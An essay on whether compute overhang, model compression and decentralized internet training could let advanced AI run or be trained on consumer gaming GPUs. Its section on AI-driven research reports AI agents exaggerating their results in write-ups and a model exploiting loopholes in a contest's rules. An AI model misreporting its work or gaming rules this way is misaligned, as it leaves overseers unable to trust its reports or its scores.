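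This argument also gives less reason than the one from the cortex to expect advanced AI on gaming cards. The models that store the most knowledge are very large and run in data centers, so the big labs would benefit first. A hobbyist would have to add the ingredient to an open-weight model small enough to run at home.

### Would someone have found it already?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is the best-known advocate of the opposing view. On this view, if a far more powerful method existed, someone would already have found at least a weak version, because even that would be worth a lot of money. Its developers could make up for its flaws with more hardware, higher speed or more copies. By the time the method reached human level, they would already have used these advantages, so none would be left to cause a jump.

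Byrnes replies that a weak version of a brain-like AI would not be worth much, because it would have to compete with language models. Language models become useful early by imitating what people have written, whereas a brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go and chess by playing against itself. It would attract little money or attention until it could do something language models can't. Byrnes thinks that by then it would need only a little more work to become superhuman.

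Byrnes also argues that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck let the method do impressive things but kept it below superhuman level through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one.

AlphaZero's history supports Christiano more than Byrnes, though. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. AlphaZero followed in 2017 and used thousands of Google's AI chips to play its practice games. The weaker method was already famous, and a rich company with a data center took the next step. Byrnes also allows that an early brain-like AI might make money in robotics, which would give investors some warning.

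### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It measured each jump by how many years early the progress came:

size of jump = progress made ÷ usual progress per year − years since the last data point

AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new invention raises it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least 10 years, classed those of at least 100 as "large", and called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break unmistakable.

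| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| Robust, 10 years or more | 20 | 16 |
| Robust, 100 years or more | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused all 14 large, robust jumps. Nuclear weapons advanced the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress. The first transatlantic telegraph cable advanced the speed of sending a message across the ocean by about 2,000 years of progress.

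Neither of the two AI trends jumped ahead by even 10 years' worth of progress. One was the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was accuracy in image recognition when AlexNet appeared in 2012, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of contest results to compare it with. AlexNet transformed the field mostly through the work that followed it.

The third row of the table, which shows that 16 of the 38 trends had a jump of that kind at some point, is a better comparison than the last row, which people often quote as the base rate (12 of 38, or 32 percent). The last row covers only jumps worth a century of progress, and AI algorithms improve so fast that closing the whole 5-million-fold gap overnight would equal only 4 to 34 years of progress. The 32 percent figure is also too high as an estimate for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked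 likely to contain jumps.

About 1.4 percent of AI Impacts' new data points were large, robust jumps, or roughly 2 percent with smaller robust jumps included. If a trend gained one data point a year, the 2 percent rate would imply an 18 percent chance of at least one jump in ten years. Counting by calendar year gives only 1 or 2 percent per decade, because some of the trends cover centuries with few data points. Both estimates include jumps of any size above 10 years of progress and come from a hand-picked set of trends, so they are rough guides at best to the next decade.

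AI Impacts left out the first appearance of each technology, since going from none to one is always an infinite jump. A supporter of the overhang scenario might say that the first human-level AI would be such a case. AI Impacts answers that an important invention nearly always improves some older measure too, such as how well people turn resources into profit, and those measures rarely jump.

AI Impacts gives a similar answer to the idea that intelligence is one simple algorithm. People have invented many simple things, and few of them caused jumps, so expecting a jump from intelligence requires a reason to think it is unusual. The cortex argument is meant to provide that reason.

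### Byrnes's exceptions

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare. The exceptions he gives are wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

The suitcase and the bat show that people can overlook a simple, profitable idea for decades. But each was a modest improvement to a familiar product, nowhere near a thousandfold gain. Bitcoin drew on work from the 1990s, and the coins were worth almost nothing for more than a year after the 2009 launch, so investors had plenty of time to notice it.

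The chain reaction is the best of the four, but physicists discovered fission in 1938, and the United States needed until 1945 and a vast industrial program to build a bomb. AI Impacts also found no clear improvement in the cost-effectiveness of explosives. An algorithm might spread much faster because it needs no uranium plants, but the history of the bomb isn't evidence that it would.

### What the Riemann hypothesis shows

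Byrnes's other example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. A proof would earn a million-dollar prize and lasting fame, yet nobody had found one. Byrnes suggested that the proof might be elegant in hindsight but very hard to find, like the simple core of intelligence.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

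This supports Byrnes on one point, which is that the lack of a brain-like algorithm today is weak evidence that nobody will find one soon. A proof existed, but highly motivated people had failed to find it in 167 years of trying. Experts were also poor at predicting when it would come. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. A group of forecasters with strong track records gave only a 10 percent chance that any further problem on the same million-dollar prize list would be solved by the end of the year.

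But the proof does not look like a simple idea that everyone had missed. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A short proof may still turn up, but this one took an expert and a powerful AI model months.

There were also signs that something like it was coming. Williams recounts that in May an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. The company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another on the prize list, in September and released hundreds of smaller results in October. Someone following the tools' progress, and not just the one problem, would have seen about six months of rapid improvement. That is closer to Christiano's picture, although the progress was much faster than most people expected.

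The example can't settle the disagreement about profitable technologies, because an incomplete proof earns nothing, while a learning algorithm that is only half as good as hoped might still earn a great deal. A new algorithm is also harder to check. Lean can confirm a proof with near certainty, but researchers have to train a model with the algorithm to see whether it works, and success in a small experiment may not carry over to a large one.

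The proof also counts against Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain research aids in the same class as Google or a programming library. Alpöge guided the search but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

### What equipment a discoverer needs

If making the discovery requires a data center, only a few companies can do it. Barnett (2025) estimated how much computation past discoveries took in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in the first stage of training two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP of the experiments described in the original paper and noted the combined speed of the chips when the paper gave enough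 detail.

About half of the 36 would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. About half would also have been possible with no more total computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Nine needed almost no computation, mainly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and didn't require training a whole model, though some of the nine needed thousands of chips for a short test.

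| Innovation | Year | FLOP in the published experiments | Time on one RTX 4090 at 40 percent of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 1 week |
| FlashAttention (faster use of chip memory) | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 3.6 months |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | 50 years |
| Multi-head latent attention (less memory for long texts) | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 75 years |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 185 years |

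"Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, reports experiments run on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Together, the chips were about as fast as a single RTX 4090 at 32-bit precision, though they had much more memory. So the most important innovation on the list came from experiments that a hobbyist could now repeat at home in about a week.

However, the computation needed to make a discovery has been rising. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount, the total grew 2.5-fold a year, while the computation a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold a year. Barnett projects that if this continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, which is almost 500 years on one RTX 4090.

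These figures understate the computing power behind the discoveries because they leave out failed experiments, earlier research and later tests at larger scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was only about eightfold in the smallest runs that Gundlach and colleagues compared, so an inventor with one card might find a great algorithm and not realize how good it is. On the other hand, the discoveries may have required less computing power than their inventors used, since researchers with less of it might have used it more carefully.

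By Barnett's classification, companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations and academics produced 7, so small experiments have not made outsiders the main source of progress either. All 36 improved a kind of model that people already knew how to build. A new paradigm might again begin with small experiments, as Byrnes expects, but none of the 36 is a new paradigm from outside the field's mainstream.

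### Could AI make the discovery?

AI agents can run far more experiments than a person, so an AI may make the discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test by Epoch AI. The agents had to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Researchers had recently published that method, and the models had never seen it.

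OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. Both also exaggerated their results in their write-ups. The test covers only one discovery, a fairly ordinary improvement to existing models, but an agent that can't match it is unlikely to invent a new paradigm alone.

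Agents do better when they can keep improving a score. In a contest to train a small image-recognition network as fast as possible, earlier models mostly made minor adjustments such as shortening the training schedule, while Fable added new ideas, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. (As the title suggests, it also exploited loopholes in the rules.)

Such gains had not visibly sped up the field as a whole by August 2026. That month METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, which compares the pace of public discoveries in several fields. METR found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and that mathematics had accelerated somewhat. It found no clear change in seven long-running measures of algorithmic efficiency, including chess programs and the training of small language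 models.

Progress inside the labs may be different. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had eleven weeks of access to the company's staff and internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement, an index of benchmark scores, showed 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up.

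Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

The two results are compatible, because Epoch AI tested agents working alone while METR measured a whole company in which people choose the research and AI helps carry it out. If the pace doubled, with algorithmic gains rising from tenfold to a hundredfold a year, progress would still be gradual, but the 5-million-fold gap would close in a little over three years instead of seven. But METR's index also rises when a company uses more computing power, so it doesn't show that algorithms alone are improving at that rate. It is even weaker evidence about a new paradigm, because nobody can clearly specify the task of finding one.

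Byrnes doubts that language models will find the new paradigm, and says it would matter little to his argument if they did. But it would affect who gets the algorithm first. The companies with the best research agents also own or rent the largest data centers, and they have good commercial reasons to keep a discovery secret. METR thinks it quite plausible that they already keep smaller efficiency gains secret. Owners of gaming cards might not learn of the algorithm until it leaked or someone else found it.

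## What one consumer GPU can run

Once a model's parameters are public, a gamer still needs a card that can run them. The obstacle is usually memory.

### From parameters to tokens per second

For each new token, a card has to read all the parameters the model uses. With a single user, the reading takes much longer than the arithmetic, so the maximum speed is roughly:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

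A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, so it fits in the 32 GB of memory on an RTX 5090. The card reads 1,792 GB a second from that memory and has to read the whole model for each token, so it can write at most 112 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone reads. Each token takes about 64 billion FLOP, so at that speed the card uses 3.4 percent of its 16-bit arithmetic capacity.

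A machine with enough memory to hold a model can still run it slowly. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) does the same calculation for a 70-billion-parameter model that takes 38 GB at 4 bits, too much for an RTX 5090. A computer with Apple's M4 Max chip can hold it because the chip's graphics processor shares the main memory. But that memory delivers only 400 GB a second, so the computer generates 10 or 11 tokens a second, compared with about 90 on an H100.

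The largest open-weight models are far too big for the memory of any gaming card. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released K3 in July 2026, and the company's page for the model, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI stores them in a 4-bit format, so they take up about 1.4 TB. That would fill 44 RTX 5090s, which would cost $88,000 at the launch price. A single RTX 5090 has only about 2 percent of the memory K3 needs, but it could do the arithmetic for about 1,000 tokens a second, because K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token.

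Actual speeds are often well below the maximum because the software is immature. *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (2026) compared three generations of GPUs and found that programs often used the newest one least well. In *Silicon Showdown* (2026), a test of high-end consumer hardware, the older RTX 4090 began answering more than twice as quickly as the RTX 5090. Programmers can probably fix much of this, so owners of recent cards can expect some extra speed without any new discovery.

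### What else has to fit

The parameters share the card's memory with the context, which is the text the model is working on. The model keeps intermediate results for every token of context so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the largest model a card can hold with this formula:

memory = 0.54 bytes × parameters + 6.6 GiB for 8,000 tokens of context + 2 GiB for other software

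Epoch AI estimated that an RTX 4090 can run a model of up to 27 billion parameters and an RTX 5090 one of up to 40 billion. Both figures are slightly low because Epoch AI took "24 GB" to mean 24 billion bytes, while the RTX 4090 has 24 GiB (one GiB is 1.07 GB). With that corrected, the limits are about 30 billion and 46 billion.

Longer contexts reduce these limits. Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and Epoch AI estimated that 20,000 tokens of context would take 15 GiB of memory. That would reduce the largest model that fits from 46 billion parameters to 30 billion on an RTX 5090, and from 30 billion to 14 billion on an RTX 4090.

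Most gamers have much less memory than this, though claims about what "a gaming GPU" can run usually describe the top card on sale. By the same formula, a 16 GB card holds about 15 billion parameters, and the 12 GB RTX 3060, the most common card on Steam in July 2026, holds about 7 billion. On an 8 GB card, which a quarter of Steam users have, the context and other software would leave no room for parameters, so the owner has to shorten the context to run even a small model.

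### Ways to run a larger model

Moonshot AI already releases K3 at 4 bits per parameter, which achieves most of the memory savings possible through quantization. Even at one bit per parameter, the lowest possible, K3 would fill 11 RTX 5090s, and models lose ability long before they reach one bit. *Silicon Showdown* describes a "wall" at 70 to 80 billion parameters. To run a model of that size on one card, the user must either quantize it to 2 or 3 bits, which makes it less intelligent, or move part of it to the PC's main memory, which makes it very slow.

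A model designed for a small memory can get past this limit. Nvidia built Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, which has 74 billion parameters, to fit in 24 GB. Bartlett (2026), in *A 74B model at 128K, on one used 3090*, reported about 90 tokens a second on an RTX 3090, a card from 2020. If the whole model was on the card, its parameters took at most 2.5 bits each. The model may have lost some ability at so few bits, which a speed measurement would not show.

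Bartlett's card also held a context of 128,000 tokens. At Epoch AI's 2025 rate, that context would have taken more than 100 GiB, so newer designs must store context far more compactly. In K3, 69 of the 93 layers use a method called linear attention, which needs the same amount of storage for any length of text.

Another option is to keep most of the model in the PC's main memory. This works best for a mixture-of-experts model such as K3, which has 896 experts and picks 16 of them for each token. The choice changes from token to token, so all 896 must be available, but the computer reads only about 52 GB per token instead of 1.4 TB. Sending 52 GB to an RTX 4090 would still take 1.6 seconds, so it is usually faster to let the PC's main processor do the arithmetic for the experts stored in main memory.

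For *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026), Axel Labs filmed a 748-billion-parameter model generating 79 tokens a second on a computer with a single gaming GPU. At that speed, the card's PCIe slot can transfer only about 0.4 GB per token, so the CPU presumably did much of the computation.

But unlike a typical gaming PC, the machine had a server processor and used 468 GiB of main memory. That is about seven times as much as in the PC Tom's Hardware used to test AI on gaming cards for *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*. With memory chips in short supply, few people will buy that much.

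Distillation makes the model smaller. In September 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Four months later, DeepSeek trained a model of the same size on the outputs of its much larger R1, and the new model scored 62 percent, according to Epoch AI's data. Distillation requires someone to build the larger model first, and a small model can't store as many facts as a large one.

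### Why data centers get more from each chip

A gaming card serving one user reads 16 GB of parameters to produce each token. A data center chip can read the same 16 GB once and produce the next token for many users at the same time, which is called batching. Each extra user adds arithmetic but hardly any parameter reading, so the total number of tokens per second rises until the chip is doing arithmetic as fast as it can.

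For the 32-billion-parameter model, an H100 reaches that point at about 74 users, when it generates around 15,000 tokens a second in total. That is nearly 140 times the rate of an RTX 5090 serving one user, although the H100 can do less than five times as much arithmetic. These are upper limits, because the chip also has to store and read each user's context. Companies get closer to them by spreading a model over many chips and by using model designs that store context compactly.

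A home computer can also batch requests, but it soon runs short of memory or computing power. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports tests of several small AI computers. The fastest generated 19.8 tokens a second for one user. With eight requests at once, the highest total was 40.0 tokens a second, or 5 per request.

At the other extreme, Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* Writing that many would take more than 4 million RTX 5090s, each running day and night at 112 tokens a second. The number of GPUs actually needed is smaller, since many of those tokens are probably text that the models read, and they read much faster than they write.

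Long reasoning makes this difference matter more. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model from August 2026, scores 35 without reasoning, 44 with a medium amount and 52 with the maximum on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks, according to figures collected by the cloud vendor Qubrid. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports that the model wrote 128 million tokens to complete a later version of the index. The model takes up 17 GB at 4 bits, so an RTX 5090 could write at most 105 tokens a second and would need at least two weeks to run the tests one after another.

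Someone with an RTX 5090 might still get a single answer sooner at home than from a company that hosts the model, as long as the reasoning fits in memory. Artificial Analysis measured 64 tokens a second from these companies. The data center's advantage is that it can work on thousands of problems at once.

Teams of AI agents are therefore much better suited to data centers. If a hundred agents took turns on one RTX 5090, each would generate about one token a second. Running them as a batch would be faster, but the card would then need enough memory for a hundred contexts at once.

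The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lets a model use up to 100 million tokens in a single attempt at a simulated cyberattack. An RTX 5090 would need ten days to write that many, though again much of it is probably text the model rereads. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that such a run costs $1.19 with the hosted model DeepSeek V4 Pro. People who run large jobs at home are therefore more likely to want privacy or control than to save money.

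### How far behind gaming cards are

In its August 2025 study, Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on one gaming card matched the best models overall from 6 to 12 months earlier. It drew one line through the scores of the leading single-card models over time and another through those of the leading models overall, then measured the average lag between the two.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
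|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined score on several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model from the Korean company LG that fits on an RTX 5090, scored 74 percent in July 2025.

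Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer than the benchmarks suggest. The table is consistent with this, since the lag is much longer on LM Arena, where people judge the answers to their own questions. The other three rows overlap, because the combined index included both MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond at the time. But even on LM Arena the single-card models were catching up, gaining 125 points a year while the best models overall gained 80.

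Nobody seems to have repeated the study with late-2026 models, but a newer result offers a comparison. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that the model's score of 52 equaled that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point below those of GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion). GLM-5.2 had come out only two months earlier. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecast that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months. Qwen 3.8 27B already runs on that card and nearly matches GLM-5.2 on this index.

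The score probably overstates the small model's ability. The model needs very long reasoning to reach it, and a single index can't measure how well a model handles unfamiliar work. Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, had used the previous version, Qwen3.6-27B, almost daily. In a comment that Willison quoted in June, he called it very capable but said he used it for "small mundane tasks".

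Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable, either. Artificial Analysis has changed the tests, so Qwen 3.8 27B now scores 20. That is still well above the median for open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion parameters, which Artificial Analysis puts at 11. It also lists a successor, Qwen4 35B A3B.

### How far behind open-weight models are

A gaming card can't run a company's best model if the company keeps the parameters secret, so gaming cards are at least as far behind the best closed models as open-weight models are. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. From 2023 to October 2025, the average was three months.

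Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up when its score was statistically indistinguishable from the closed model's. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the lag was six months. Even six months may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and labs don't always release their best models.

Several later measurements are similar. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short cybersecurity tasks and a model released almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. In 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 in cyber tasks in October 2026 and about 7 months in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber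 tasks than the strongest closed American models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent figures. On December 3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was at a level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

If GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models when it came out in June 2026, and Qwen 3.8 27B nearly matched it in August, then the models a gaming card could run were roughly six months behind by August. That estimate is at the short end of Epoch AI's 2025 range, and it relies on the same index that may overrate small models.

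Expressing the lag in months can also hide a change in what people measure. Cloutier and colleagues argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so tracking the gap over several years with one fixed set of benchmarks is a mistake. A small model might match last year's best model on science questions but remain much further behind on jobs that take an agent several days.

### How fast the cost of running a model falls

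Among the best-value models, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). The paper calculated the cost of running each model by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price on offer.

Part of that decline comes from cheaper hardware and from competition. To limit the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which are hard to sell at a large markup because any company can host them. On GPQA-Diamond, the cost fell 4.6-fold a year. They then divided by the improvement in hardware prices, which left 3.2-fold a year for better algorithms, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that this is close to the threefold estimate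 for training.

Price declines varied widely around the average, from 1.7-fold a year for the lowest GPQA-Diamond scores to 31-fold for the highest. The threefold rate applies only to models that set a new record for value. When all open-weight models are included, the same method shows no algorithmic improvement on GPQA-Diamond.

These rates can't be applied directly to gaming cards, because prices can fall without models getting smaller. A company can cut its costs with a mixture of experts, which reads fewer parameters per token, but a card still has to hold all of them in memory. Gundlach and colleagues also found that ordinary models gave better value than mixtures of experts at the lowest scores. They suggest that each expert must exceed a certain size to be useful.

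Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. So matching last year's abilities on a gaming card keeps getting cheaper, even though the best results require more computation each year.

### Gradual diffusion or a jump

Existing cards have gained new language-model abilities gradually. If the lag behind data centers stays at 6 to 12 months, anything a gaming card can do will already have been available from data centers for at least six months. A discovery that removed the lag overnight would move card owners forward by 6 to 12 months.

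A model running on one consumer GPU could still be dangerous. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. But the most capable AI would still be in data centers, whose owners could use the new algorithm too.

Gradual progress hasn't used up the overhang, though, because a card running a model for one person leaves about 97 percent of its arithmetic capacity idle. A method that generated many tokens each time the card read the parameters could let an RTX 5090 run the model up to 30 times faster. At that speed, two weeks of reasoning would take about half a day.

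Qwen 3.8 27B can already draft several tokens ahead and check them together, although Tom's Hardware found that some of its test systems lacked the memory for this. Another model, Clover, can write whole blocks of text in parallel, but Bartlett notes that llama.cpp still runs it one token at a time.

Such a discovery would help gaming cards much more than data centers, which already use most of their arithmetic capacity by batching requests. It would make models faster rather than smarter, but a faster model can reason for longer in the same time, and longer reasoning can improve its answers, as Qwen 3.8 27B's rise from 35 to 52 shows.

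The amount of memory is a stricter limit, but nobody knows how capable a model that fits in 32 GB can become. Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model rose from 38 to 52 on the index between two versions released a few months apart, without getting any bigger. Models of this size show no sign yet of having stopped improving, so a large one-time gain remains possible.

The steady lag is also weak evidence about how soon a new paradigm would run on consumer GPUs. Small language models follow large ones closely because their makers can distill the large models and copy published methods. A new kind of algorithm would have no larger predecessor to follow and might first work on a single GPU.

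Whether a human-level AI fits on one consumer GPU depends on how much knowledge it has to store. If it needs 100 GB, as Byrnes later estimated, most of that knowledge would have to stay in main memory. The Axel Labs demonstration makes this arrangement more plausible, since its language model generates 79 tokens a second with about 95 percent of its parameters outside the card. A well-equipped PC can also have 100 GB of main memory, though it would be much slower than the server's.

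## Joining many consumer GPUs to train one model

At its 32-bit peak speed, one RTX 4090 would need 24 years to do the 6 × 10²² FLOP of the brain-based training estimate, and about 190,000 years to match the training of Grok 4. Training advanced AI on gaming cards therefore requires combining many of them. The cards are in different homes, so they have to exchange data over ordinary internet connections.

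### Why training needs constant communication

At each training step, a model predicts a batch of text, and the computer calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that gives how much and in which direction to change each parameter to improve the prediction. The computer then adjusts the parameters. The simplest way to share this work among machines is data parallelism, where each machine has a full copy of the model and handles part of each batch. The machines must average their gradients at every step to keep their copies identical. A gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, and a large training run has hundreds of thousands of steps.

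Data centers can do this because their links are extremely fast. According to Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, the InfiniBand networks that connect servers carry up to 3.2 terabits a second. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), so it is more than 50,000 times slower. Even a business line of 10 gigabits a second could exchange the gradients of a model with only 560 million parameters in under a second, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*

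Epoch AI calculates how long it would take to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home connections with plain data parallelism. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million tokens.

- **Number of updates:** 14.8 trillion ÷ 63 million ≈ 235,000
- **Time per update:** 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days
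- **Total:** 235,000 × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

The factor of 2 comes from the machines sending partial sums first and the finished average afterward. Adding more gamers' machines wouldn't help, since each one would still have to send about twice the size of the model at every step. No gaming card could hold a full copy of such a model, either.

### Sending fewer and smaller updates

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), which lets each machine train alone for many steps between exchanges. At each exchange, the machines calculate how far their copies have moved on average:

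average change = average over all machines of (parameters now − parameters at the last exchange)

They apply this change, plus some momentum from earlier exchanges, to the shared model, and all start again from the result. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo worked with up to 500 local steps and only a small loss of quality, which would cut the 5,000 years to 10 years.

Developers can also compress the updates. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, using 8 bits per number in the updates instead of 32. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each machine sent only the 64 largest numbers from every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position in the block. That is 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The machine saves what it left out and adds it to the next update, so small changes accumulate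 until they are large enough to send.

| Method | Reduction in data sent | Time to send a DeepSeek-V3-sized run's updates at 60 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | none | 5,000 years |
| DiLoCo, 500 local steps | 500-fold | 10 years |
| The same with 4-bit numbers | 4,000-fold | 15 months |
| Covenant-72B's settings (30 local steps, 146-fold compression) | 4,400-fold | 14 months |

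Using 500 local steps with 146-fold compression would in theory cut the time to 25 days, but none of the runs described below combined such extreme settings.

DiLoCo reduces the total data sent, but at each exchange every machine still has to send its whole update at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. The averages arrive a few steps late, which does little harm. Its tests used two or four copies of models with up to a billion parameters. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reduces waiting by having each machine mix its parameters with those of a few others instead of computing an exact average across all machines. Its tests also used models of up to about a billion parameters.

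Google's latest version lets machines train at different speeds. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a central program merges updates from whichever groups of chips have sent them, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. A group that breaks down misses some updates and catches up later.

All these methods require each participant to hold a full copy of the model. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the machine stores gradients and running averages alongside the parameters. A 24-gigabyte card can therefore train a model of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, unless it moves data in and out of the PC's main memory. In the larger DiLoCo runs, each participant was a server with eight data-center GPUs.

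### Splitting the model between machines

Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers among machines, so no machine needs room for the whole model. The first machine runs the first few layers and sends the results to the second, which runs the next few, and so on. Corrections then pass through the machines in reverse order.

SWARM, a 2023 method, splits a model's layers into groups and assigns several machines to each group over the internet, so that work can go around a machine that is slow or has left. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) says SWARM trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model over 200-megabit links at about half the normal speed. The method suits larger models better because doubling the width of the layers quadruples the arithmetic each machine has to do but only doubles the data it has to send.

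Long works at Pluralis, a company that has developed this approach further. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest system. The model's layers would normally pass on 5,120 numbers per token. For a 4,096-token text, that is 671 megabits, which would take 11 seconds to upload from a typical home. Pluralis designed the layers so that their output always varies in only about 51 directions. A machine can then send about 51 numbers per token, and the next machine can reconstruct all 5,120 exactly. This cuts the upload to a tenth of a second. The design also makes the model less flexible, with 8.6 billion adjustable parameters where an ordinary model of the same shape would have 12 billion.

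### Why reinforcement learning tolerates slow links

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model attempts each problem several times and a program scores the attempts. The developer then adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which machines can do without communicating with each other. They download the current model and send back text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, which a home connection can upload in a few thousandths of a second.

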